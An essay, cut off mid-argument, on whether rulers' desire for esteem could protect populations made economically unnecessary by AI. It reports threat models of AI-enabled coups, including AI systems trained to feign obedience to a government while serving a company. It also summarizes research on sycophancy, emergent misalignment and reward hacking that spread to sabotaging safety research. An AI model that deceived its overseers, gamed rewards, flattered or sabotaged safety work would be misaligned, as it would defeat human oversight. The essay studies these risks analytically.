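# Whether rulers' desire for legitimacy and esteem can protect people they do not need

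## What people lose when rulers no longer need them

Rulers want obedience, and many also want approval. For most of history, a king who lost his people's approval also risked losing their labor, their taxes and their service in his army. With advanced artificial intelligence, a government could use machines to farm, keep the books and fight, and might stay rich and safe whatever its people thought of it. The people would then live on what the government chose to give them, and their good opinion might be the only thing they still had that it could want. How far that would protect them depends partly on AI but mostly on rulers, about whom psychology and history offer a good deal of evidence.

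### What rulers have needed people for

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on the politics of AI that replaces human labor, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and affect who stays in power, through votes or a credible threat to the regime. A state that depends on income taxes gains when incomes rise, so it pays for schools, roads, courts and a safety net that lets people take risks. The people it educates can then ask for more. Companies act on similar incentives. Silicon Valley firms, for example, do their engineers' laundry because the engineers could leave.

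In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states need not only workers and taxpayers but also clerks, soldiers, and a public that mostly pays its taxes and follows the rules without constant enforcement. They draw on the social scientist Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance pushed states toward more inclusive institutions, because a state that needed a motivated army from the general population had a reason to educate that population and give it political rights. They also write that autocrats' investment in education and the rule of law in South Korea and Taiwan helped bring about democracy roughly two generations later.

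Harsher dictatorships have the same weakness. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its police with people, who come from some part of the population and will not put up with unlimited harm to it. They can overthrow the government or stand aside while others do, and a single officer can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues call voting an explicit means of keeping a state in line with what people want, and the state's everyday dependence on people an implicit one. They suspect that the implicit one may matter more, though it is hard to be sure because no state has ever existed without it.

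All of this is leverage, the ability to change what a ruler does by giving or withholding something the ruler wants. It works regardless of the ruler's character. Drago and Laine recall Adam Smith's remark that his dinner did not depend on the benevolence of the butcher, the brewer or the baker. They worry that after AI replaces labor, people would depend on benevolence for their dinner.

It is debatable how much of the good treatment people now enjoy comes from their leverage. Drago and Laine name two other causes: the moral ideas of the Enlightenment and the wealth that made helping the poor affordable. They also grant that cultures and institutions are slow to change, but they use historical examples to argue that incentives matter most. In one example, which they take from McInnes and colleagues, bronze was scarce, so only a small chariot-riding elite could carry it, and that elite dominated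 the battlefield. Iron could arm a large part of the population, and as massed infantry replaced the chariots, power spread and economic inequality fell. Such a broad example cannot rule out other causes, but it is what one would expect if rulers treat people better when they need more of them to fight. AI would push the number they need toward zero.

### How AI removes each constraint

Earlier machines made workers more useful, but a factory owner who kept adding machines eventually ran short of people to work alongside them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that this shortage has kept the stock of machines from growing explosively. If AI and dexterous robots can replace almost all skilled labor, this limit disappears. Robots can then extract materials, assemble more robots, and build the factories and power plants needed to make still more, so a general strike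 would stop very little production.

As wages fall, so do the taxes that workers pay. Drago and Laine expect states to live increasingly on the profits of AI companies and of the firms that use AI. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied only 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country. They call the result the intelligence curse, in which powerful actors who have general-purpose AI lose their incentive to invest in people. They base the idea on the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and hardly needs its people's taxes or labor, but they think AI would be worse than oil. Oil requires people to pump and ship it, and it runs out, so a ruler who depends on it has some reason to develop other industries, whereas AI requires no such workers and does not run out.

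Drago and Laine accept the common reply that people will always want humans in some jobs, such as teaching, but they ask who would pay. A state that gets nothing from educated citizens has no financial reason to fund schools. Competition makes this worse, since a government that taxed its AI companies to support everyone could fall behind a rival that did not. Kulveit and colleagues see the same pressure throughout the state. Each government's fear that others will automate first is enough to create it, even if nobody plots against the public.

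A less obvious loss is human officials. Each clerk, judge or inspector who handles a law has some discretion over how to apply it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI administrators under firm control would not take bribes, build private power bases or defy an order out of personal conviction. Governments would find this attractive, but citizens would lose officials with a conscience along with the corrupt ones. Law that AI drafts and interprets might also become too complicated for people to use without AI help, including when they want to use it against the state.

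The change would be sharpest in the use of force. With autonomous weapons, a leader no longer needs large numbers of people to go along with a military action, and he can write permissions into software instead of relying on soldiers' habits of obedience. Drago and Laine are unsure whether this makes coups easier or harder on balance. Revolt has been the last resort of people without a vote, and Kulveit and colleagues think a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it put any pressure on the government. Drago and Laine concede that fear of revolt has led some autocrats to build welfare states, but they doubt this would keep working. A regime can also withdraw concessions it made under threat once the threat is gone. AI would add to what the sociologist Michael Mann called infrastructural power, a state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions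 throughout its territory, and cheap drones could make an armed uprising hopeless.

Elections might continue, at least in form, after rulers stop needing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to risk less by ignoring them, because a government that rolled back civil liberties would have less tax revenue and less cooperation to lose. Generous redistribution would not restore the balance, because citizens who relied on the state for a share of the wealth that AI generates would lose their economic leverage over the state and give it leverage over them. They would become a dependent population, meaning people who live on what a ruler provides and cannot enforce any claim to it.

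People whom rulers no longer need might still live well. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people are comfortable and perhaps richer than ever but have very little influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in the middle of a wealthy economy. Drago and Laine argue that the best most people could expect by default is "benevolent charity". Their hopeful model is Norway, which had a stable democracy and a fairly clean bureaucracy before it found oil. They argue that neither competition nor greed has a built-in stopping point, even if abundance makes the charity cheap.

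They also consider what powerful individuals would want once they no longer needed anybody, and mention colonizing Mars, excavating the oceans, private pleasure and security. They do not mention admiration, which, unlike these other wants, would have to come from other minds.

### Who might hold the power

Power is still fairly widely spread. *Extreme power concentration*, a briefing from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, notes that electoral democracies have over two billion inhabitants, that even the richest country's share of world GDP is no higher than 25 percent, and that every company's share is below 1 percent.

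*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a roughly 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The essay appeared under a pseudonym in the newsletter of the research group Forethought on November 26, 2026. Its estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task, arrives this century, and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend.

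More than half of that risk involves heads of government. In the most likely scenarios, either an autocratic state pulls ahead of the democratic ones in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy allies with one of the top AI companies. The company-leader routes add up to only about 8 percent, mainly because a company's own government can watch the company's power grow and is strong enough to step in. All these numbers are one person's gut estimates, combined with a simple model that takes more detailed gut estimates as its input. The ranges are wide, so the numbers justify little more than taking the scenario seriously.

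In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) describes how a government might fail to stop a company from overpowering it. Once AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could turn into an enormous lead in capability. The police and army might then have to rely on the leading company's systems, because nothing else could defend against them. If the company had trained those systems to obey its chief executive, they would appear to serve the government while serving the company. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* lists leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to use AI to seize power, and warns that this could happen even in established democracies.

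The assumption about alignment also matters because a wish for esteem can protect people only if somebody who has that wish is in charge. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a future in which power gradually passes to AI systems and institutions that no person steers, and in that future there may be nobody whose vanity or conscience could help anyone. The number 25 matters too, because even in a group that small, members may care a good deal what the others think of them.

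### Approval as the leverage that remains

A ruler has legitimacy when people believe he has a right to rule. Obedience does not prove legitimacy, since people will obey an occupying army without believing it has a right to rule. A ruler has esteem when people think well of him, whether for his ability, his goodness, or some other admirable quality. Of these, only goodness has much to do with how he treats the weak. A conqueror can have an undisputed title to his throne and enormous esteem for his victories while the people who depend on him go hungry.

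A ruler's motive for wanting approval is instrumental if he wants it for what it brings, such as obedience, taxes or safety from revolt. It is intrinsic if he would want approval even when it brought nothing else. A ruler can easily have both motives, and it is hard to tell how strong each one is while he needs his people. AI would make this clear, because machines that produce the revenue and guard the palace do so whether or not anyone thinks the ruler is rightful. Most of his instrumental motive for pleasing his subjects would disappear, and he would have to be moved mainly by whatever intrinsic motive he has.

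Much then depends on whether the ruler cares about the opinion of his subjects, his peers or future generations. Subjects know best how he treats them, but they have the least to offer him or threaten him with. Peers, such as other heads of state or fellow members of a small ruling group, may still be able to trade with him, ally against him or shut him out, so he can still have an instrumental motive for seeking their esteem. Future generations can do nothing for him while he lives, so if he cares what they will think of him, his motive is intrinsic almost by definition.

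A ruler's kindness, his wish to be thought kind, and the population's power to use that wish are three different things. A kind ruler cares how people fare and will feed a hungry district even if nobody else ever hears about it. A ruler who wants a reputation for kindness may feed the district just as well, provided that someone whose opinion he values will hear about it. The wish to be thought kind is attractive as a safeguard because it can influence a ruler who has no kindness, but it can protect only the people whose treatment that audience notices.

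When a ruler wants people's approval but does not otherwise need them, they have power over him only if they can make that approval depend on what he does. If they will cheer regardless, or if he can punish them for not cheering, they have no leverage, however vain he is. They may still benefit when he wants to impress somebody else, but then that other audience has the leverage and may prefer to use it for other purposes. An autocrat's vanity is therefore no evidence that his subjects had leverage over him. His generosity is only weak evidence that the desire for esteem protects anyone, since he may have been kind or afraid of a revolt.

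A ruler's desire for esteem protects people he does not need only if several conditions hold together. He must want esteem even when it brings him nothing else. The audience whose esteem he wants must judge him partly by how he treats these particular people, but it may care more about victories or monuments. It must be able to see that treatment, and it must be hard to fool, because otherwise he can settle for cosmetic satisfaction, which means gaining esteem through appearances without treating people in a way that deserves it. He must also be unable to replace that audience with substitute admirers, such as courtiers, selected favorites or AI systems that supply admiration in place of the population.

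This protection fails if any one of the five conditions fails. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about a third of the time. The conditions are probably not independent, though, because a ruler who cares whether he deserves his reputation is also less likely to fake it or to surround himself with flatterers. The protection therefore depends heavily on what kind of approval the ruler wants.

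## Why a ruler who needs nobody might still want approval

### When rule depended on opinion

The most obvious reason for a ruler to want approval is that he cannot rule without it. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the philosopher David Hume found it surprising that the few govern the many so easily when the many are always stronger. He concluded that rulers depend on opinion alone, even in the most despotic states. Hume wrote that a sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

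Hume divided this opinion into two kinds. People hold an opinion of interest when they think government benefits them and no other government they could easily get would do better. They hold an opinion of right when they think the ruler is legitimate, or that owners are entitled to their property. Hume did not think fear could replace these beliefs. A tyrant can personally hurt only the few people within reach, so anyone farther away who fears him fears the people who would carry out his orders. Those people must accept his authority themselves or presume that others do.

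Étienne de La Boétie had turned the same idea into an appeal two centuries earlier, in *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*. He asked where a tyrant gets enough eyes to spy on people, and enough arms to beat them, if they do not lend him their own. He argued that if people stopped giving the tyrant things, he would fall without anyone attacking him, like a colossus that has lost its pedestal.

La Boétie argued that a tyrant needs the cooperation of everyone who farms, pays or fights for him, which means he needs the approval of the whole population. For Hume, a despot needs only the good opinion of "those who have the force in their hands", so he can neglect the peasants as long as the guards are content. Even before AI, then, a despot's need for approval might have protected unarmed people only as far as armed people cared about them.

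La Boétie's tyrant needed other people to watch and fight for him, but a ruler with machines that could do both would not. Hume's point that one man's bodily force reaches only a short way would no longer protect people either, because the machines would extend the ruler's force. He might still depend for a while on the engineers who build and repair the machines, as earlier tyrants depended on their palace guards. Once AI could do the engineers' work too, he would no longer need anyone's approval at home.

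It is unclear how much legitimacy contributes to obedience, even now. In *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy*, Marquez (2015) argues that explanations based on legitimacy conceal very different, and often inconsistent, accounts of why people obey. He thinks social scientists should drop the concept and describe the specific mechanisms instead. One such mechanism is habit. La Boétie had already argued that people who grow up under a tyrant obey him without regret because they have never known anything else.

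If Marquez is right, rulers never depended on belief in their right to rule as much as Hume supposed, so a ruler who acquires an army of machines gives up less than Hume would have thought. Yet rulers behave as if that belief mattered. Dukalskis and Gerschewski (2017) point out in *What Autocracies Say (and What Citizens Hear)* that all autocracies say something about why they deserve power, though some say more than others. Rulers may overestimate how much such claims help them, or see them as an easy precaution. They may also want to hear that they deserve power.

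### Rulers who justify themselves to themselves

The sociologist Max Weber observed that fortunate people are seldom satisfied with good fortune alone and also need to know that they have a right to it. The political scientist Rodney Barker (2001) builds on this remark in *King John's Christmas cards*, arguing that rulers are the main audience for their own claims to legitimacy. The title refers to a poem by A. A. Milne about a friendless king who got Christmas cards only from himself. When rulers do seek recognition from others, Barker argues, they seek it mostly from their associates and much less from the general public.

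Barker concludes that presidential palaces are there to impress the presidents themselves. Much of his evidence concerns displays that very few people saw. Henry III of England spent the equivalent of two years' royal income on Westminster Abbey, probably for the benefit of a tiny fraction of the population. The carvings on Trajan's Column in Rome celebrate the emperor's victories, but archaeologists need binoculars to study them. Saddam Hussein had many palaces, and ordinary Iraqis entered only when the regime brought them in to deter American and British air raids.

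Some of this behavior also has an instrumental explanation, since a ruler's officials and soldiers have to believe in him even if the public never sees the ceremony. Henry V spent almost as much on reburying Richard II, whom Henry's father had overthrown, as he had on his father's funeral. The medievalist Paul Strohm reads this as a political move to strengthen a dynasty with a doubtful claim to the throne, while Barker stresses that Henry himself was the most privileged spectator. The funeral fits both readings, and Barker offers the need for self-justification as a hypothesis to explain what rulers regularly do, without claiming that it predicts anything.

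Barker notes that Louis XIV's image-makers addressed future generations among their audiences. This is some evidence that real rulers want approval for its own sake, because a concern for posterity is harder to explain as a means to something else.

A ruler's desire for approval would not necessarily help his subjects. If he mainly has to convince himself and his friends, he can do so without consulting the people he rules. Barker says that objects are better than people at acknowledging a ruler's authority, because they are more malleable, more reliable and always available. He was writing about paintings and palaces, but the description would also fit an AI courtier.

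Weber adds that someone who is better off wants to see his advantage as deserved, and so tends to blame other people for their disadvantage. A ruler who lives in luxury beside a neglected population could justify himself by treating them better, but it would be easier to decide that they are lazy, ungrateful or inferior. In that case his need for legitimacy would leave them worse off than indifference would, because an indifferent ruler has no reason to think badly of them.

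Still, some conduct is hard to justify even to oneself. The political scientist Inis Claude, whom Barker quotes, wrote that people in power have consciences to satisfy and cannot comfortably see themselves as usurpers or tyrants. Conscience probably does more to prevent massacres than to prevent neglect, since a ruler can neglect people for years without ever deciding to.

### Wanting praise and wanting to deserve it

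Adam Smith, who did not count on the butcher's benevolence, also described a motive that does not depend on payment. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, he wrote that people want both praise and praiseworthiness, which means deserving praise even if nobody ever gives it. They also dread deserving blame, whether or not anyone blames them.

A ruler who loves only praise needs an audience, but it can be any audience whose praise he can hear and enjoy. Praise he wins by deception satisfies him as much as praise he deserves. A ruler who wants to be praiseworthy gains nothing from deceiving people, because he would still know the truth. He wants his own approval, or that of what Smith called the impartial spectator, an imagined observer who knows the facts and has no stake in them.

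Dependent people would be much safer with a ruler who wants to deserve praise, but their safety would depend entirely on his own standards and his honesty with himself. He might sincerely think that a ruler deserves praise for conquest or great buildings. His opinion of how good and rightful he is might also bear little relation to what he does.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau was more worried about the effects of wanting recognition. In *Challenges to Creating an Egalitarian Society* (2024), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson explains that he thought people deeply need others to respect, esteem and love them, a need he called amour-propre. People could satisfy it by esteeming one another equally if they had suitable institutions, but under other conditions it becomes a desire to be admired more than everyone else. Those who win that admiration then build institutions that keep them on top and let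 them pass their position to their descendants.

In Rousseau's account, the winner wants esteem from the same people he wants to stand above. Anderson argues that this kind of vanity helps create and sustain social hierarchies. A ruler moved by it may want his subjects to be well enough to admire him but too low to rival him. Xenophon and Hegel asked whether praise from people so far beneath him could satisfy him.

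Anderson also describes a setting in which the desire for esteem did restrain people. She draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who studied how nomadic hunter-gatherers stay roughly equal even though humans, like the other African apes, readily form hierarchies. A hunter who shares his meat feels proud because the band esteems him, while one who refuses is derided and feels ashamed. If contempt doesn't change his behavior, the band can ostracize him, abandon him or, in extreme cases, kill him.

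In such a band, the people whose esteem mattered also had leverage. This may help explain why people want a good reputation for its own sake. If a bad reputation was dangerous for long enough, the desire to avoid one could persist after the danger had gone, much as a taste for sugar persists in people who have plenty to eat. But people developed this desire among others who could punish them, and there is much less experience of how it affects someone whom nobody can punish.

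### What psychologists have found about status and power

To test whether people want esteem for its own sake, the psychologist Cameron Anderson, with Hildreth and Howland, reviewed research from several fields in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (2015). They defined status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person, as distinct from power over them or wealth. They reasoned that a fundamental motive should affect health and well-being, drive a wide range of behavior, not be a by-product of another motive, and appear in people of all kinds.

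They concluded that the desire for status passes these tests. People's self-esteem and their mental and physical health appear to depend on how much status others give them. People also watch their standing closely, prefer settings that give them more of it, and react strongly when something threatens it. The pattern holds across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities. The review covers many kinds of study and gives no single measure of how strong the motive is. Nearly everyone in such studies also needs other people in daily life, so the evidence cannot show directly how much of the motive would remain in somebody who did not. The motive is unlikely to vanish, given this evidence.

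The respect of people close by seems to matter most. *The Local-Ladder Effect* (Anderson, Kraus and colleagues, 2012) reports four studies in which respect and admiration within people's face-to-face groups predicted their happiness better than their socioeconomic status did. One study followed business students through graduation, and their happiness rose or fell with their standing among their peers. A ruler's face-to-face group is his court and any other rulers he meets. This fits Barker's view, and it suggests that the respect of millions of distant subjects could matter less to a ruler's happiness than that of a few people around him.

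Evidence that power itself makes people care less about others' views is weaker. The best-known experiment, reported in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, 2006), had some students recall a time when they had power over someone and others recall a time when someone had power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their own forehead. Of those who recalled having power, 33 percent drew it so that it looked right from their own side and backward to anyone facing them, compared with 12 percent of the others. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016), a project that drew on 20 pools of student participants, repeated the experiment and found essentially no effect.

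Other results have not had such a large test. *Power Reduces the Press of the Situation* (Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, 2008) reported that people who had been thinking about having power were less swayed by others' favorable opinions of a dull task. The study used much the same method, so it deserves some of the same doubt. Remembering power over a classmate or coworker for a few minutes is also a poor model of decades of rule.

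*The Destructive Nature of Power without Status* (Fast, Halevy and Galinsky, 2012) describes an experiment on how people use power when they lack respect. The researchers gave students roles with or without power, and told them that others did or did not respect those roles. The students then chose tasks for a partner to perform. Those who had power but no respect chose more demeaning tasks, such as barking like a dog, than students in any other role. This is a single study of a brief, artificial situation. But if it applies to rulers at all, people who show a ruler that they despise him may make him crueler, so his desire for esteem could endanger people it might otherwise protect.

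### Would secure power make a ruler kinder?

In a 2026 debate about what one person would do with a superintelligence that obeyed him, the optimist argued that secure power would improve people, even though competition for power has usually made them worse. Past rulers were never secure. Many expected death or torture, for themselves and their families, if they lost their position, and they took land and labor from their subjects because they had no other way to get rich.

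He added that ignorance caused much of the suffering under dictators. In the Soviet Union, the party chief of Ryazan promised Khrushchev that he would triple the region's meat production, and slaughtered so many animals to do it that production fell sharply in later years. A ruler with a superintelligent adviser would make fewer such mistakes. He could make everyone richer than past kings while giving up almost nothing himself, and he might have centuries to reflect. The optimist thought that most people have more goodwill than ill will toward others, and that most would rather spend eternity as a hero than as a villain if both were equally easy.

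He put the chance of a good or very good outcome under a single secure ruler at 90 to 99 percent. He also gave a 1 to 10 percent chance that the sort of person most likely to gain control would be truly horrible, far outside the normal range in sadism or lack of empathy. He called his arguments and numbers very uncertain, and he preferred that nobody build such an AI until people had better plans.

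His opponent argued that subjects have usually fared worse when power was more absolute and less accountable, and that one ruler can treat different peoples very differently, as Leopold II did. Even a ruler who wanted company could keep only a chosen few people, or have new creatures made that he liked better. Rulers also tend to prefer advisers who agree with them. With an AI that never contradicted him, a ruler could become so self-important that other people seemed less important or less real to him.

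The optimist is right that security and wealth would remove many of a ruler's reasons for cruelty, but they would not give the ruler a reason to help. The optimist answers that when resources are almost unlimited, even a slight concern for other people is enough to make them rich. That works if the ruler has some concern for these particular people and no serious rivals. His opponent replied that competition among several rulers could use up any amount of resources.

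Another participant pointed out that many people today who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator would presumably want to shape opinion too. The optimist agreed that a ruler would still want to be well thought of. He thought this would mostly help, because the simplest way to be liked is to give people what they want. He granted that a ruler could instead have his AI make everyone think highly of him, but felt that this would largely defeat the purpose of being admired.

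Nearly everyone would like to be seen as a hero, but an all-powerful ruler can also order others to portray him as one. This manufactured praise might satisfy a ruler who only wants to hear praise, but not one who wants to deserve it. Most of the disagreement about heroes and villains therefore depends on which side of Smith's distinction a ruler falls.

In the optimist's account, rulers improve through criticism. He imagined a ruler who hears people call him a tyrant and a buffoon and asks his AI whether they have a point. A capable AI would flatter the ruler only if told to, and the ruler would remember giving that instruction. But the optimist conceded that leaders collect sycophants and avoid people who raise painful questions, and that this tendency could lead a ruler to ask his AI for flattery. The rulers who most need honest advice may be the most likely to stop their AI from giving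 it.

It is also unclear whether comfort improves anyone. One critic argued that people often rethink their lives because something has gone wrong, and that a ruler with endless entertainment might never do so. The optimist's own informal look at history gives his thesis only mixed support. He judged that about half of the hereditary rulers he considered, all of whom had led fairly untroubled lives, ruled well. The rest fell under the influence of the nobles around them and neglected the commoners. This is an impression, not a proper sample, but half is far below 90 percent, and only the honest AI adviser and the extra time for reflection could make up the difference. The bad rulers also resemble Barker's kings, who cared about their own circle.

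### How rulers are selected

Much depends on what kind of person gains power. Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, argues that observers exaggerate how evil powerful people are, especially leaders of rival countries. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what a person would want if he knew more, had thought for much longer and no longer had to fight for his position. Habryka thinks competition for power selects mostly for competence. A leader whose regime depends on a few supporters has to buy off cronies and crush rivals to survive, whatever he would otherwise prefer.

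On this view, Putin probably does love adoration and respect, but neither requires his admirers to suffer, and their suffering probably makes both slightly less enjoyable. Habryka guesses that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil and is more than 90 percent confident that his long-run wishes would not be terrible. Several readers disagreed with these estimates. One replied that many people enjoy terrorizing others, and that this satisfaction is different from being admired. The same reader suspected that leaders are selected above all for callousness. A callous ruler might maintain a small, pleasant world around himself and leave the rest of his resources unused.

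People who rely on a ruler for food have as much to fear from callousness as from sadism, because they can die if he merely loses interest. The path to power also does not have to favor sadists very strongly for the risk to matter. Suppose 1 percent of people have more sadism than empathy, which is roughly what the optimist in the debate guessed. If they are ten times as likely as others to reach supreme power, the chance that a given ruler is one of them is about 9 percent. If they are thirty times as likely, the chance is about 23 percent. Nobody has a good estimate of this multiplier, and callous people are surely more common than sadists in the general population.

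Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* raises the same concern about anyone who would deliberately seize power. Such people are more likely to have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. Forethought adds that these people often behave badly because they gain from it, so they might behave better once they were secure.

Narcissists want admiration more than most people do, so selection for narcissism would produce rulers who strongly want approval for its own sake. But they would be the kind of rulers Anderson describes, thin-skinned and in need of constant fawning from subordinates. Their desire for esteem would have little connection to how they treated the weak.

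A ruler who wants admiration might not want it from existing people. Habryka considers whether someone would create minds in order to be admired, and guesses that minds designed so narrowly would have little capacity to suffer. That may be reassuring about the new minds, but it does not protect the people who already exist.

### If the ruler is an AI system

An AI system might end up in charge, and it might or might not want anybody's approval. Forethought argues that AI systems could turn out kinder than human rulers. Evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers reward AI systems for appearing nice and helpful and can watch them much more closely than any society watches its members. An AI system would also be less likely than a human ruler to be sadistic or vengeful. But if a system seized power, at least part of this training would have failed. The argument concerns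 the likely effects of training and is not based on any experiment.

It also depends on whether this kind of training continues. Forethought expects future systems to get much of their training from tasks in automated environments, such as programming problems scored by a computer program. That would encourage drives such as making steady progress and solving hard problems. Systems for counseling or teaching might still get plenty of training in kindness, while systems for logistics or research might get little. A ruler that began as a logistics or research system could be very capable and not care what people thought of it.

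Even an AI system trained mainly on human approval might not want approval. It gets a reward when a person likes its answer, and it could learn to earn that reward by caring about people, by wanting to please them, or by seeking the reward itself. These motives can produce the same behavior during training, but if the system became a ruler, only one that cared about people would reliably treat them well when nobody was watching. One that wanted to please them might deceive them to keep them pleased, and one that wanted only the reward could give it to itself and ignore them.

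Training an AI system on people's approval can teach it to flatter them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it made the model too agreeable. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had been limiting flattery. This shows that a system can learn to win approval in ways that do not serve the people who give it, but not that the system wanted their esteem in anything like the human sense.

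Experiments on how training generalizes suggest that developers could easily misjudge what a system has learned. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20 percent of the time. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model had evidently learned something broader than how to write bad code, and what it learned depended on the code's apparent purpose.

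*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks, getting credit for work it had not done, also began to engage in more serious misconduct, including sabotage of safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that such cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but mostly did not develop the wider misconduct.

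These two experiments concern misconduct, and neither tests whether a system wants to be admired. But they suggest that the behavior developers reward is a poor guide to what a system will want. If an AI ruler did come to want approval, it might want it from people like those who trained it, who judged one answer at a time on a screen and did not see how anyone's life went afterward.

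## What admiration is worth from people who cannot refuse it

### Hiero's complaint

A ruler who can punish people for withholding praise will hear plenty of it, but he may not enjoy it much. Xenophon explored this problem in *Hiero*, an imagined conversation written in the fourth century BC between the visiting poet Simonides and Hiero, who had ruled Syracuse about a century earlier. Hiero had been a private citizen before he became a tyrant, which to the Greeks meant a man who ruled alone without a lawful title. Simonides asks him which life is more pleasant, and assumes it is the tyrant's, partly because tyrants hear constant praise and nobody dares to insult them to their faces.

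Hiero replies that silence is no comfort when he knows the silent wish him ill, and that he cannot enjoy praise he suspects is flattery. Simonides concedes that the sweetest praise comes from free people.

Part of Hiero's trouble is that he cannot tell whether people's affection for him is real. A private citizen can take a favor as a sign of affection because he knows nobody forced it. But frightened people imitate affection as closely as they can, and Hiero adds that those who plot against tyrants are often the ones who pretend to love them most. He would dislike forced affection even if he could always recognize it. He is in love with a young man named Dailochus, and says he would as soon harm himself as take by force what he wants Dailochus to give willingly, though he admits he would enjoy taking things by force from an enemy.

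Tyranny also leads Hiero to kill the people whose admiration would have meant most to him. He can tell who is brave, wise or just, but such people frighten him. The brave might fight for their freedom, the wise might plot, and the public might want to be led by the just. Once they are dead, he has to rely on people who are unjust, self-indulgent or servile.

Simonides asks why, in that case, no tyrant ever gives up his power. Hiero answers that leaving would ruin a tyrant, because he could never repay everyone he has robbed, jailed or killed, so he stays even though ruling makes him miserable.

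Simonides thinks a tyrant can win real love without giving up power. He says a greeting or a gift pleases people more when it comes from a ruler. Hiero objects that he also has to tax people, punish them and keep mercenaries, all of which they hate. Simonides tells him to let others do the punishing and to hand out the rewards himself, with prizes for farming, trade, soldiering and useful inventions. He says the mercenaries should protect every citizen, and Hiero should spend his own money on the city's walls, temples and harbors before his palace. Simonides promises that if Hiero competes with other rulers to make his city the happiest, his subjects will adore him and defend him with their lives.

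Hiero's subjects would be much better off under this plan, but they would have no more power than before. Simonides never suggests elections or laws that could bind the ruler, and he says that even a beloved ruler needs bodyguards, because some people grow more unruly the better he treats them. His advice about punishment would change who gets the blame for harsh treatment without making it milder. Xenophon ends the dialogue with Simonides still talking, so readers never learn whether Hiero is persuaded.

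*Hiero* is fiction, so it is evidence of what a shrewd observer of Greek politics found plausible, not of what tyrants feel. The philosopher Leo Strauss, whose book *On Tyranny* (1948) revived interest in the dialogue, suspected that Hiero exaggerates his misery. A tyrant who fears wise men has good reason to persuade a clever visitor that a tyrant's life is undesirable.

### Recognition from people the ruler looks down on

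Admiration can disappoint a ruler even when it is sincere. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel describes two people who each want the other to recognize him as a free and independent being. They fight, and each risks his life to show that he values this recognition more than survival. If one of them died, the survivor would have nobody to recognize him. But one gives in to save his life and becomes the other's servant.

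The master now has the recognition he fought for, but it is worth little to him because it comes from someone he treats almost as a tool. The servant does better in the long run, because he has to work and can see what he is capable of in the things he makes, while the master merely consumes them.

If Hiero could read minds and found that his subjects loved him, that would solve his problem. Hegel's master would still be dissatisfied, because he does not respect the person whose esteem he has. A ruler in this position could learn to respect his subjects, but it might be easier to look for admirers among his equals. Hiero says that a tyrant gets no satisfaction from being richer than private citizens, and that he measures himself against other rulers.

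The Russian-born French philosopher Alexandre Kojève thought the master's dissatisfaction could push rulers toward equality. In an essay on Strauss's book, he argued that a political leader wants recognition from as many people as possible, but only from those he considers capable of giving it. Such a leader therefore has a reason to free slaves, emancipate women and educate everyone, and he will not be fully satisfied until his state includes all of humanity. Kojève expected tyrants to help build this final state, which he called the universal and homogeneous state, a classless world state in which all citizens recognize one another as equals. *The Long View*, a review of the exchange, reproduces a passage in which he writes that a tyrant's revolutionary action has to come before the wise man can appear.

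Strauss drew a different lesson from *Hiero*. *On Tyranny and the Strauss-Kojeve Correspondences* (Chakravarty, 2008) explains that Strauss thought Xenophon accepted only knowledge as a sufficient title to rule. Force and election were not enough, and presumably universal applause would not be either. Strauss objected that only the ruler would be fully satisfied in Kojève's world state, since equally able people would have good reason to resent him. He also feared that a world tyrant would claim to be the highest authority on philosophy and persecute anyone who doubted him, and that his victims would have no foreign country to flee to.

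Kojève and Strauss also disagreed about truth. According to *Theoretical Life, Practical Life*, an article on their debate, Kojève held that ideas are true only insofar as history realizes them, while Strauss denied that anyone can possess the truth or put it into practice in this way. A ruler who shared Kojève's view could take his own success as proof that he deserved admiration, whereas Strauss's view allows that even a completely successful ruler could be wrong.

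Kojève's mechanism might work for a ruler with high standards for his admirers, but the ruler decides who meets those standards, and he may conclude that capable people are the ones who agree with him. Stalin's government taught millions of people to read and brought women into the professions, as Kojève's theory would predict. It also imprisoned or shot people for criticizing Stalin, so the much larger educated public was not free to withhold its praise.

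### The argument in steps

Hiero's complaint and Hegel's story suggest an argument that a ruler's own vanity gives him a reason to leave people free:

1. The ruler wants admiration even when it brings him nothing else.
2. Admiration satisfies him only if he believes that people give it freely.
3. He can believe this only if they really could withhold it without suffering for it.
4. Nobody other than his subjects can give him admiration that satisfies him as well.
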